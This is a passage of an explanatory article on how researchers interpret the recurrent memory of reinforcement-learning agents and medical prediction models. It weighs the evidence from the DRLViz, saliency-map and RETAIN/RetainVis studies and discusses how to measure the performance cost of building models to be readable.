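# Inspecting an agent's memory after training or building it to be readable: the evidence and the cost in task performance

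## Agent memory, the two routes to interpretability, and how cost is measured

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated building. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Many agents also have a memory, which is information they carry from one step to the next and use to choose actions. This memory usually consists of a hundred or more numbers whose meanings nobody specified in advance.

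Interpretability is the study of how to explain AI systems in terms that people understand. To understand an agent's memory, researchers can train the agent as usual and examine the memory afterwards, or restrict the design beforehand so that part of it is readable. Whether the second approach lowers performance, as people often say, depends on what one counts as a loss. Comparing the two approaches is of little use unless the explanations from both are true.

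### Why an agent needs memory

In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied an agent in a 3D world built on the game Doom. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and taking any item too early ends the game. Its only input is an image of the 90 degrees in front of it. When the red armour is straight ahead, the agent should walk forward if it already has the green armour and turn away if it doesn't. The image can be the same in both cases, so a rule that chooses an action from the current image alone can't be right in both.

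The name for this condition is partial observability: the current observation does not contain everything the agent needs to act well. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the standard formal treatment. The environment has a true state $s$, and the agent receives only an observation $o$, with probability $O(o \mid s)$. The best action then depends in general on the whole history of observations and past actions, which grows with every step. Fortunately a summary will do. The belief $b(s)$ is the probability of each possible state given the history, and two histories that produce the same belief call for the same best action. The belief also needs only one step of updating at a time. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$,

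$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. But this calculation requires a full model of the environment, and with many possible states it becomes intractable. In practice the agent has to learn some summary of its own.

A useful summary must also discard outdated information. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze of successive corridors in which each new left or right cue cancels the previous one. An agent that only retains old cues will turn the wrong way. They describe a memory update as three operations: forget part of the old content, encode the new input, and combine the two. In their tests, older recurrent networks, whose memory is opaque, handled this rewriting more robustly than transformer-based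 agents or newer structured memories did.

### What the hidden state holds

A recurrent network stores its memory in a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and $f$ is a function the network learns. The policy, the part that picks actions, then takes $h_t$ as input and assigns a probability to each available action. In the two common types, the GRU and the LSTM, $f$ contains gates, which are learned functions that set how much of each element to keep or overwrite. The Doom agent's hidden state has 128 elements, each between −1 and 1, and these must hold everything the agent retains from its past.

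Nothing in the training requires each element to stand for one thing. Take two facts, each worth 0 or 1: $g$, the agent holds the green armour, and $w$, there is a wall on its left. A network could keep $g$ in one element and $w$ in another, or it could keep $(g+w)/2$ in the first and $(g-w)/2$ in the second. The next layer can recover $g$ by adding the two elements and $w$ by subtracting the second from the first, so no information is lost and the agent can earn exactly the same reward. But someone who watched only the first element couldn't tell whether the agent had the armour and no wall on its left or a wall there and no armour, because the element is 0.5 in both cases.

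*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this argument. Multiplying a representation by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that follow, leaves the model's outputs identical but changes what every element means. This holds only where the architecture treats all directions alike. A GRU does not, because its gates act on each element separately, which gives some reason to treat single elements as special. That reason is weak, because even then a network may represent a feature as a combination of elements, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out.

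A further complication is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In one of their small models, five features shared two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This works when each feature is rarely active, but it causes some interference between them. A single element in such a network will respond to several unrelated things. Still, some elements have a plain meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers a decade ago inspected recurrent networks trained on text and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the line.

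The hidden-state vector as a whole looks more promising than its single elements, which may be unreliable. Lambrechts and colleagues chose tasks in which they could compute or approximate the correct belief, and measured how much information the hidden state shared with it. The shared information grew as the network learned, and agents with more of it earned higher returns. Information about variables irrelevant to the task declined. The hidden state therefore contains information about the belief, but the measurement doesn't show where in the vector that information is or whether the policy uses it.

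### Two routes, and a practice between them

Post-hoc interpretability means analyzing a trained model without changing its design or weights. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend it for multi-agent systems because it can be applied to existing models. A model is interpretable by design if its makers constrained its architecture or training so that people can read part of its computation. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) give decision trees and policies written as short programs as examples from reinforcement learning.

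Terminology varies widely ("intrinsic" and "model-based" are both common names for the second route), and the two routes are not sharply separated. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an early source of the distinction, warned that it was not absolute.

One practice falls between the two routes. A researcher changes a component of a trained network and then fine-tunes the result, which means training it a little further until its score recovers. The change might be to insert a bottleneck, a narrow or discrete layer through which all information on some path must pass. This isn't strictly post-hoc analysis, because fine-tuning changes the weights, but the network wasn't designed to be readable from the start either. Poupart and colleagues discuss a similar practice, extracting a simple policy from a complex one, and classify it under post-hoc methods in one place and under intrinsically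 interpretable models in another.

However the method is classified, the researcher ends up reading the altered network. An explanation of that network applies to the original only to the extent that both compute their actions in the same way, and equal scores do not show that they do. The loss in task performance is unusually easy to measure, because the original network serves as the baseline.

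### What counts as a cost

The performance cost of a constraint is

$$C = S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{constrained}},$$

where $S$ is the score on the same task, higher being better, with data, inputs and compute matched. A negative $C$ means that the constrained model did better. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, explain why one might expect $C$ to be positive: a constraint shrinks the set of models that training can choose from, and the most accurate one may drop out. They say only that this can happen, and note that a constraint which fits the problem may raise accuracy. Others are less cautious, and *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) still calls the trade-off fundamental.

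Matching the two agents is harder than the formula implies, because settings unrelated to readability also affect the score. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of agent on a walking task with network layers of 32, 64 and 256 neurons, and the score rose with each increase. In a maze task, changing the number of copies of the environment that ran in parallel also changed the result, even with the same total experience. If a designer gives a readable agent layers of 32 neurons so that people can follow them, and compares it with an opaque agent with layers of 256, some of the gap in score comes from size. That difference may be a real consequence of making the agent readable, but the comparison gives little evidence of what a readable agent of equal size would score.

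The task must also need memory. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. In their version of the game Battleship, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while another sees a grid of all its earlier shots. The gap between their scores is how much a good memory could improve performance. On a task without such a gap, a readable memory might do as well as any other merely because no memory helps.

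Chance also affects the measured cost, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same program can end with very different scores. In an invented example, researchers train an ordinary agent five times and get scores of 78, 81, 84, 87 and 90. Five runs of a readable agent give 75, 79, 82, 86 and 88. The averages are 84 and 82, so the measured cost is 2 points. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 5 points within each group, and a 95% confidence interval for the cost runs from roughly −5 to +9. The results are therefore compatible with a readability constraint that lowers the score by nine points and with one that raises it by five. Researchers who trained each agent only once could have got 90 and 75 and reported a cost of 15 points, or 78 and 88 and reported a gain of 10.

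These ten runs are too few to show either that readability lowers performance by two points or that it doesn't lower performance at all. With thirty runs per design and the same averages and spread, the interval for the loss would shrink to about −0.6 to +4.6 points, which would rule out a loss of nine points but not a loss of zero. With a hundred runs per design, the interval would be about 0.6 to 3.4, which would establish a loss even though it is smaller than the spread between runs. Tao and colleagues used thirty runs for their main comparisons and five for the one on parallel environments. A claim that readability doesn't lower performance also requires stating how large a loss would matter and finding an interval that excludes it.

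The score is also only one of the things a constraint can use up:

- Training compute: an added objective or a second training stage takes processor time. Poupart and colleagues call the distillation of a trained policy into a simpler one computationally expensive.
- Running cost: the finished agent may need more time or storage for each action.
- Human labelling: if the agent must work through concepts that people have named, someone has to choose the concepts and often mark them in the training data.
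- Narrower applicability: a design may work only where people can list the relevant quantities in advance.

These costs do not add up to a single number. A design could match its baseline's score and still be out of reach for anyone who can't pay for the labels. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe that companies mostly use off-the-shelf general-purpose models because they lack the expertise to build custom readable ones. No benchmark records the need for that expertise as a cost.

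Post-hoc analysis doesn't change the agent's score, which is its main appeal, but it takes work, much of which must be repeated for the next trained model. The resulting explanation may also be incomplete or wrong. Poupart and colleagues, who favour this route, concede that its methods are prone to illusions and that the metrics they generate often predict little. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people will trust an agent based on it.

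### Faithfulness, and the evidence for it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produces the model's behaviour. It can be clear, plausible and acceptable to experts without being faithful. Evidence of faithfulness falls into roughly four levels of strength.

The weakest evidence is a visual pattern, as when an analyst plots the hidden state over time and notices that one element rises whenever the red armour comes into view. Such patterns can establish little. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that the images of handwritten digits that most strongly activated a single unit shared a visible trait, such as a diagonal stroke, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units. Madsen and colleagues argue that people cannot know what a true explanation looks like, so a picture that matches their intuitions proves nothing.

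A probe is a more disciplined test. The researcher records the hidden state at many moments, together with a label such as "holds the green armour", trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state, and tests it on moments not used in training. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A high AUC shows only that the information can be extracted from the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes did equally well on untrained networks, so a probe needs an untrained network as a control. Even if the probe does better on the trained network, the policy may not use the information it found. The shared information that Lambrechts and colleagues measured is evidence of the same strength as a probe result.

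Finding out whether the agent uses the information requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose the probe has identified a direction in the hidden state that encodes having the green armour. The researcher can shift the hidden state along that direction while the agent stands before the red armour without having the green one. If the agent uses this information, it should now walk forward and lose the game. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component, for example by setting it to zero. Interventions can mislead because the network may never produce the altered hidden state by itself, and the agent may then perform badly only because it is damaged. A random change of equal size is a sensible control for this. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, since the network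 may hold the same fact in a second place.

The strongest evidence is an account of the full mechanism by which the network writes a fact into memory, keeps it, erases it and turns it into an action. The account must be complete enough to predict what the agent will do in situations that were not used to develop it. An intervention on one direction supports one step in this mechanism but not the others.

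Models that are interpretable by design have to pass the same tests, because the constraint usually covers only part of the network. Attention weights, for example, set how much each input or past step contributes to a result. The network computes them from the current data, using a rule it learned in training. The weights are easy to read, but Madsen and colleagues point out that when they apply to the states of a recurrent network, each state may already mix several inputs. A large weight on the twelfth step therefore does not establish that the twelfth input mattered.

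## DRLViz: displaying the memory of a trained Doom agent

DRLViz is an interactive display of everything the Doom agent's memory held during a game, next to what the agent saw and did at the time. Jaunet and colleagues published it in the journal *Computer Graphics Forum* in 2020, after a first version in 2019. They chose to inspect the memory after training to avoid a trade-off between performance and interpretability. They contrast this with RetainVis, a medical tool whose makers altered the underlying network, which Jaunet and colleagues say lowered its performance. The value of DRLViz depends on whether its users come to understand the agent correctly.

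### The agent and its task

At each step the agent receives a colour image of 112 by 64 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, and one fully connected layer reduce it to a list of features. A GRU uses these features to update the 128-element hidden state, and a last layer uses that state to compute probabilities for five actions: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right. After training on five million frames, the agent always takes the most probable action. The image can affect the action only through the hidden state, so any information the agent uses to choose an action must be in those 128 numbers at that step.

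The walls and the four items change position at random in every game. The agent earns 0.5 for each item it collects in the right order. If it collects a wrong one, it loses 0.25 and the game. It also loses 0.0001 per step. The game ends after 525 steps if the agent has neither won nor lost by then.

### From hidden states to a heat-map

Similar displays already existed for recurrent networks that process text. In LSTMVis, as Jaunet and colleagues describe it, each memory element is a line on a plot, and a user who selects part of a sentence sees which elements were most active there. Another tool, RNNbow, displays the gradients from a network's training instead of its decisions. The sentence provides most of the context needed to interpret a pattern in a text network, but for an agent the user has to know where it was, what was in view and what it did next. *Investigating Action Encodings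 in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the tools designed for language as ill-suited to linking environment, memory and behaviour.

For DRLViz, Jaunet and colleagues let the trained agent play 20 games with different layouts. At every step they saved the image, the action probabilities, the hidden state and information from the simulator, such as the agent's position. The display shows the hidden states of one game as a grid of up to 67,200 cells, with a column for each step and a row for each element, so each row shows how one element changed during the game. Negative values are blue, positive values orange and values near zero grey.

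The rows start in an arbitrary order, and users can sort them. Write $h_{t,i}$ for the value of element $i$ at step $t$, in a game of $n$ steps. In slightly tidied notation, the main criteria are:

$$\text{activation}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|, \qquad \text{change}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|,$$

$$\text{stable}_i = \frac{1}{\text{change}_i}, \qquad \text{similar}_i = \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in K} h_{t,i} \right|.$$

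Here $K$ is an interval of $k$ steps that the user selected. Despite its name, the "similar" criterion gives the highest rank to the elements whose average in the interval differs most from their average over the game.

An invented game of 100 steps shows how much the choice matters. One memory element stays at 0.9 throughout. A second distinguishes the two halves of the game, staying at −0.6 for the first 50 steps and at 0.6 for the last 50. A third alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step. The user selects the last 50 steps for the "similar" criterion.

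| Element | Activation | Change | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag | 60 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Flickering | 10 | 19.8 | 0 |

The flag is the only element that distinguishes the two halves of the game, and the last criterion is the only one that ranks it first. The "activation" and "stable" criteria rank the element that never changes higher, although "stable" works better on a short interval, where the flag is constant too. The user must already suspect which interval matters.

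Jaunet and colleagues describe the elements with the highest activation as those most involved in decisions. They argue that modern training methods make an unused feature highly unlikely to have a high value. But the last layer multiplies each element by a learned weight for each action. An element at 0.9 with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the action's score before the network converts scores to probabilities, while an element at 0.1 with a weight of 3 adds 0.3. The colours leave out these weights. Jaunet and colleagues considered gradients, which do take the weights into account, but rejected them because they wanted to study whole games and because showing both would have made the tool harder to use.

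Below the heat-map, DRLViz plots "derived metrics": the agent's health, the moments when it collects an item, whether an item is in view and at what angle, how much the agent is turning, and how ambiguous its decision is. A user can drag one of these curves over the heat-map and look for a row that changes with it. Most of the metrics need the simulator's record of the game, which a robot in a real building would not have. The ambiguity score is 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities, and the authors give its range as 0 to 1. But with five actions the variance can't exceed 0.16, so even a completely certain agent scores 0.84.

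Another view uses t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. Each dot is the hidden state at one step, and the user can draw a loop around a cluster to see the corresponding part of the game. All three specialists who evaluated DRLViz found this view the most useful. However, a cluster does not necessarily mean that the agent is pursuing a distinct goal. A GRU computes each hidden state partly from the one before, so consecutive steps will often lie close together anyway.

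### What three experts found

The three evaluators were researchers who build such agents. After a 10-minute demonstration, each explored the recorded games for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire. Expert 1 had designed both the agent and the task, and the paper calls him the primary collaborator in designing and building DRLViz. In *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later account of his doctoral work, Jaunet writes that the three experts took no part in designing the tool. This contradicts the paper, whose statement is more specific. Jaunet adds that early reviewers considered the evaluation a weak point.

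Expert 3 revised his interpretation of one memory element as he checked more games. In the first game, the element was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so he thought it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another game, the element was grey at the start, when no armour was in view, whereas the first game had begun with the red armour in view. In a third, the green armour was in view from the start and the element was orange throughout. He concluded that the element recorded having seen an armour, not just the green one. But it also stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even with the red armour in view, so he added that it encoded having collected the green armour as well.

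Checking more games improved his reading, and a single game would have misled him, but his final claim is broader than his first and harder to refute. The same observations fit a simpler code in which grey means the agent has seen no armour so far, blue means it has seen only the red armour, and orange means it has seen the green armour. They do not show whether orange stands for seeing the green armour or collecting it, since a competent agent usually collects it soon after seeing it. Setting the element to its orange value before the agent has found the green armour could separate some of these readings, but the experts could only watch recordings.

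Expert 1 found two memory elements that were blue while the agent looked for the last item and grey for most of the rest of the game. He thought they recorded that the agent had collected the health pack, the third item. But they turned blue four steps before the agent collected it, so they could at least as plausibly indicate that the agent was about to collect it. He also saw the agent return to a dead end it had already escaped, and concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. The agent might equally have stored the dead end and failed to use that information.

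Expert 2 saw the agent pass the blue sphere early in a game without any visible change in its memory. He first thought the agent had not perceived the sphere, but later decided it had ignored the sphere on purpose. The experts concluded from such observations that the agent pursues one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, not where it saw the others. That strategy is plausible for this task, but nobody tested whether the experts could predict the agent's next move better with DRLViz than with a plain video of the game.

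Jaunet and colleagues write that DRLViz cannot confirm or refute the experts' findings, which are hints for hypotheses to study by other means, such as statistics. Because the findings are visual patterns, they are the weakest kind of evidence for faithfulness.

### Setting half the memory to zero

Jaunet and colleagues did run one intervention, on a different agent with 512 memory elements and a simpler task, collecting health packs while avoiding poison vials. They set the same elements of the hidden state to zero before each decision. They compared the full memory with two reduced versions, one that kept the 256 most active elements and one that kept only 12 elements that had looked meaningful in the display. Each figure below is an average over 100 games.

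| Elements kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| 256 most active | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |
| 12 chosen by eye | 462.27 | 34.38 | 4.91 | 78.04 |

With half its memory, the agent survived 2% fewer steps and collected slightly more health packs. The table has no measure of spread, so these differences could be due to chance. Jaunet and colleagues hypothesize that at least 256 memory elements are non-essential, which seems right for the score on this task.

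This redundancy is limited, though. The researchers removed the least active half of the memory, and they had noticed that fewer than 50 elements were highly active throughout a game while the rest were grey or lit up only briefly. Replacing a number near zero with zero changes little, so the result shows that the memory was larger than the agent needed, but not that the agent stored the same fact more than once. Removing the 256 most active elements would have been a more demanding test.

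With only 12 of its 512 memory elements, about 2%, the agent survived 92% as long as it did with all of them, but its decisions were constantly ambiguous, and it ran in circles and bumped into walls. Judging whether the display had picked out special elements would require the score with 12 elements chosen at random, and also the score of an agent with no memory of the past. Zeroing all 512 elements would not give that second score, because the current image reaches the action through the same elements, so the agent would lose the image too. A fairer baseline would erase the previous hidden state at each step and leave the new image intact.

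None of these scores shows what an element means. If an element encodes the agent's health, zeroing it should cause a particular mistake, such as taking risks when health is low, and not just a shorter game. In a follow-up that comes closer to such a test, Jaunet describes a web page where visitors try different ways of reducing a Doom agent's memory. The best reduction kept the quarter of the elements that changed most, plus some that the researchers chose by hand. They chose these because their patterns suggested a link to the last item, which the agent had had trouble reaching after earlier reductions. If the researchers interpreted these elements correctly, keeping them should help the agent reach that item. The evidence would be much stronger with a comparison that kept the same number of extra elements chosen at random.

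### Saliency maps and the danger of unfalsifiable readings

DRLViz can also overlay the agent's view with a saliency map, a heat map showing which pixels the network's output is most sensitive to. One method blurs a small patch of the image, reruns the network, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Another computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

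Jaunet and colleagues used these maps to explain exceptions in their examples with the health-pack agent. Some elements were active when a health pack was in view, except during one stretch of five steps. The saliency map did not highlight the pack then either, so the agent may not have perceived it. Another element seemed to encode the agent's health, because it turned blue when the agent picked up poison. It did not change for one vial, although the saliency map showed that the agent had noticed the vial. Jaunet and colleagues suggested that the agent had mistakenly treated this vial as dodged. Either explanation may be true, but if an analyst can always attribute a mismatch to the agent's failure to perceive or to its false belief, no recording can disprove the interpretation.

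Interpretations of this kind are common. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers on agents and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about behaviour. Of these papers' 46 such claims, 40 inferred something about what the agent had learned, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that to be false.

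They propose that researchers state in advance which concept is salient, what the agent has learned about it and which behaviour results, and then change the game to test the claim. They did this for two Atari games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map lights up around the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the pattern differed depending on where the tunnel was, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

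In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with a fixed number, random numbers, a falling count or occasional zeros. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it had before. They also tested the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had no detectable effect on their saliency.

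Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining. The Breakout result allows a partial defence of the maps, because a map could correctly show which pixels affect the output even if the human claim about tunnels is false. The mistake would then lie in inferring concepts from pixels. The agents in these experiments had no recurrent memory. The researchers expect parts of their approach to carry over to recurrent agents, but warn that repeated interventions would not work well because such agents can memorise earlier ones.

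Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, extend saliency to memory by computing how strongly each past image affects the agent's present decision. Because maps of single games can suffer from selection bias, they also average the influence of each part of the past over many games. Their benchmark has a fully visible and a partly hidden version of every game. In the fully visible version the current image is sufficient, so nearly all the influence should come from the most recent part of the game. But in all seven memory designs they trained, the influence was spread over the whole game, including irrelevant history. They report that unfamiliar situations can contaminate an agent's memory in this way and disturb its behaviour long afterwards. A strong trace of a past event in memory therefore does not prove that the event matters to the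 task, even if the trace affects the agent's estimates.

### Later pictures of recurrent memory, and how far researchers tested them

*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented DRLIVE, a close successor to DRLViz. DRLIVE ranks the memory cells of Atari agents by several metrics and lets users alter the agent's input to see how a cell responds. This tests what the cell detects, but not what it contributes to the action, because altering the input changes many other cells too.

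Much recent work combines pictures with probes. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) includes maps of an agent's memory, in which each dot is one task, and linear probes fitted on 64 tasks and scored on 256 others. On a counting task, the probes recovered every count almost perfectly for every training seed. The maps ordered the tasks by count most clearly for one seed, although the probe scores for the other seeds were just as high. Someone who looked only at the maps might have concluded that some of the agents remembered less.

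Probe results can also be overinterpreted. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders used an agent's hidden state to recover its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, which the paper takes as support for memory and planning. But if an agent moves regularly, its future is partly predictable, and information about its present position and heading could be enough for the decoder. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes cycles in the hidden states of well-trained agents. The cycles remained when the researchers carried the memory over from one episode to the next, so memory resets can't be the cause. This does not show that the agent's actions depend on the cycles.

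*μVLA* (2026) adds interventions to the visual inspection of memory. It studies a robot-control model whose recurrent memory consists of 64 vectors. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube, then an empty table, then several cubes from which it must pick the matching colour. A plot of how much the memory changes at each step peaks sharply when the first cube disappears and when the candidates appear. In separate conditions, the researchers added random noise to the memory before every step or froze it in its first state. These tests can show whether the robot needs an intact memory that it can update, but not which part of the memory holds the colour. The frozen state may already contain the colour, because the cube is visible from the start.

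To test a particular interpretation of an agent's memory, a researcher has to write chosen content into the memory and predict the resulting behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the agent formed and carried out the inferior plans the researchers intended.

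## RETAIN and RetainVis: a recurrent network altered to show its reasons

RETAIN is a neural network that uses a patient's medical record to predict whether a doctor will soon diagnose a disease. Like an agent, it must condense a long history into one output, but it takes no actions. The published results for RetainVis, a visual tool built on a modified RETAIN, do not show a loss of performance, although Jaunet and colleagues cite it as an example of one.

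### How RETAIN reaches a prediction

Attention weights in a recurrent network usually apply to its hidden states. The model in *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) instead applies them to a simple representation of each patient visit and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

A visit $j$ enters as a list $x_j$, with a 1 for every diagnosis, drug or procedure code on record and a 0 for every other code. A prediction then takes five steps:

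1. A matrix turns the visit into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers: $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. Each code has its own column in $W_{emb}$, and the embedding is the sum of the columns for that visit's codes. Nothing from other visits enters.
2. A recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest and gives each visit a number. The softmax function converts these numbers to positive visit weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1.
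3. A second recurrent network, also reading backwards, gives each visit a list $\beta_j$ of variable weights between −1 and 1, one for each element of the embedding.
4. The model multiplies and adds: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element.
5. For a single disease, the score is $w \cdot c + b$, with learned $w$ and $b$, and the logistic function converts it to a probability.

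Because steps 1, 4 and 5 only multiply and add, the score splits into one term per code and visit. The contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \; w \cdot \left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k},$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$. The contributions and $b$ add up exactly to the score.

Take an invented patient with two visits, a model with two-element embeddings, $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -2.4$.

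| Visit | Code | Embedding | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 × (1 + 0) = 0.2 |
| 2 | Heart valve disease | (1, 2) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6 |
| 2 | Anticoagulant | (−1, 1) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.4 |

The contributions sum to 1.4, most of it from valve disease. The score is −1.0 and the predicted risk is about 27%. With the first visit's weights, the valve disease code would have contributed 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the same code can contribute different amounts at different visits.

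The formula is exact for the weights the model computed, but it does not cover how the codes influenced those weights, so the table may not predict the risk for a different record. If the anticoagulant were removed and the weights stayed the same, the score would rise by 0.4 and the risk would rise to 35%. But the recurrent networks would then read a different record and could compute different weights. If $\alpha$ became 0.7 and 0.3, with $\beta$ unchanged, the score would be 0.7 + 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.1 and the risk would fall to 25%.

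This second path is visible in the one patient whom Choi and colleagues present in detail, who had skin problems, then heart trouble and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed little. Adding two heart drugs to the record lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. The embeddings for those two conditions had not changed, so the recurrent networks must have changed the weights. Part of the drugs' effect was therefore attributed to other codes. Reversing the order of the visits cut the predicted risk to 9.0%, also entirely through the weights, because the other steps ignore order.

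RETAIN makes the last stage of its computation readable, but the hidden states of its two recurrent networks are as opaque as those of any other recurrent network.

Readable contributions are also easy to mistake for medical facts. Choi and colleagues take the lower predicted risk to suggest that proper medication can help the patient. In the later RetainVis work, the heart disease drugs bisoprolol and carvedilol contributed strongly to the predicted risk of heart failure. By the same reasoning, these drugs would be harmful, but a more likely explanation is that people who take them tend to have heart disease.

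### What RETAIN cost

Choi and colleagues trained the model on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. The records covered 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, with 18 months of medical codes for each patient.

| Model | AUC | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.7900 ± 0.0111 | 0.15 |
| Simple feedforward network on code counts | 0.8256 ± 0.0096 | 0.25 |
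| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.8706 ± 0.0080 | 10.3 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 ± 0.0081 | 10.8 |

The measured drop in performance is 0.0001, about one eightieth of a standard deviation. If the two errors are independent, a 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.022 to +0.022. Both models were tested on the same patients, which probably makes the real interval narrower. But the standard deviations come from bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on random resamples of the data, and they leave out variation between training runs. Choi and colleagues also describe a search over layer sizes for RETAIN but fix the baselines' layers at 256 units, which may have helped RETAIN a little.

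RETAIN took roughly three times as long to train as the ordinary network. It needed about 30 epochs at 10.8 seconds each, or 324 seconds, while the ordinary network needed about 10 epochs at 10.3 seconds each, or 103 seconds. Both times were trivial, and the two models were almost equally fast once trained.

RETAIN does show a small loss on a second task, reported in the paper's appendix, which was to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. On average, the ordinary network's top five guesses included 55.18% of the actual diagnoses and RETAIN's included 54.25%. With ten guesses, the figures were 69.09% and 67.74%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that RETAIN is slightly inferior here. They give no error bars, but any evidence for a trade-off in this family of models comes from this task rather than the heart-failure result.

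An independent study had a similar result. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to forecast the blood glucose of people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead. On two datasets of six patients each, its typical error was 19.49 and 20.29 mg/dL, against 19.27 and 19.68 for an ordinary LSTM. The standard deviations were about 6 and 2.4, so the differences could easily be due to chance. RETAIN did slightly better on both datasets on a clinical measure that also considers how predictions change over time. A single decision tree, the most readable model in the comparison, had errors of 24.45 and 23.87.

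These scores do not transfer directly to an agent. They are useful in RETAIN because its inputs are named codes, whereas the same formula applied to the Doom agent would score individual pixels. RETAIN also reprocesses the whole history for every new prediction, instead of updating a fixed-size memory. In a Doom game of 525 steps, an ordinary recurrent network makes 525 updates, while each of RETAIN's two recurrent networks would need 1 + 2 + … + 525, or 138,075.

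### What RetainVis changed, and what happened to the scores

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, built their tool for medical experts who wanted to ask what-if questions and correct the model. RetainVis is the display, and the network behind it is called RetainEX. It differs from RETAIN in three ways:

- Each recurrent network reads the visits in both directions, not only backwards.
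- The networks that compute the weights also receive the time since the previous visit, in three forms: the interval itself, its reciprocal, and a version that decays slowly as the interval grows.
- The model has two embedding matrices. The first feeds the recurrent networks and the second supplies the values that the weights multiply.

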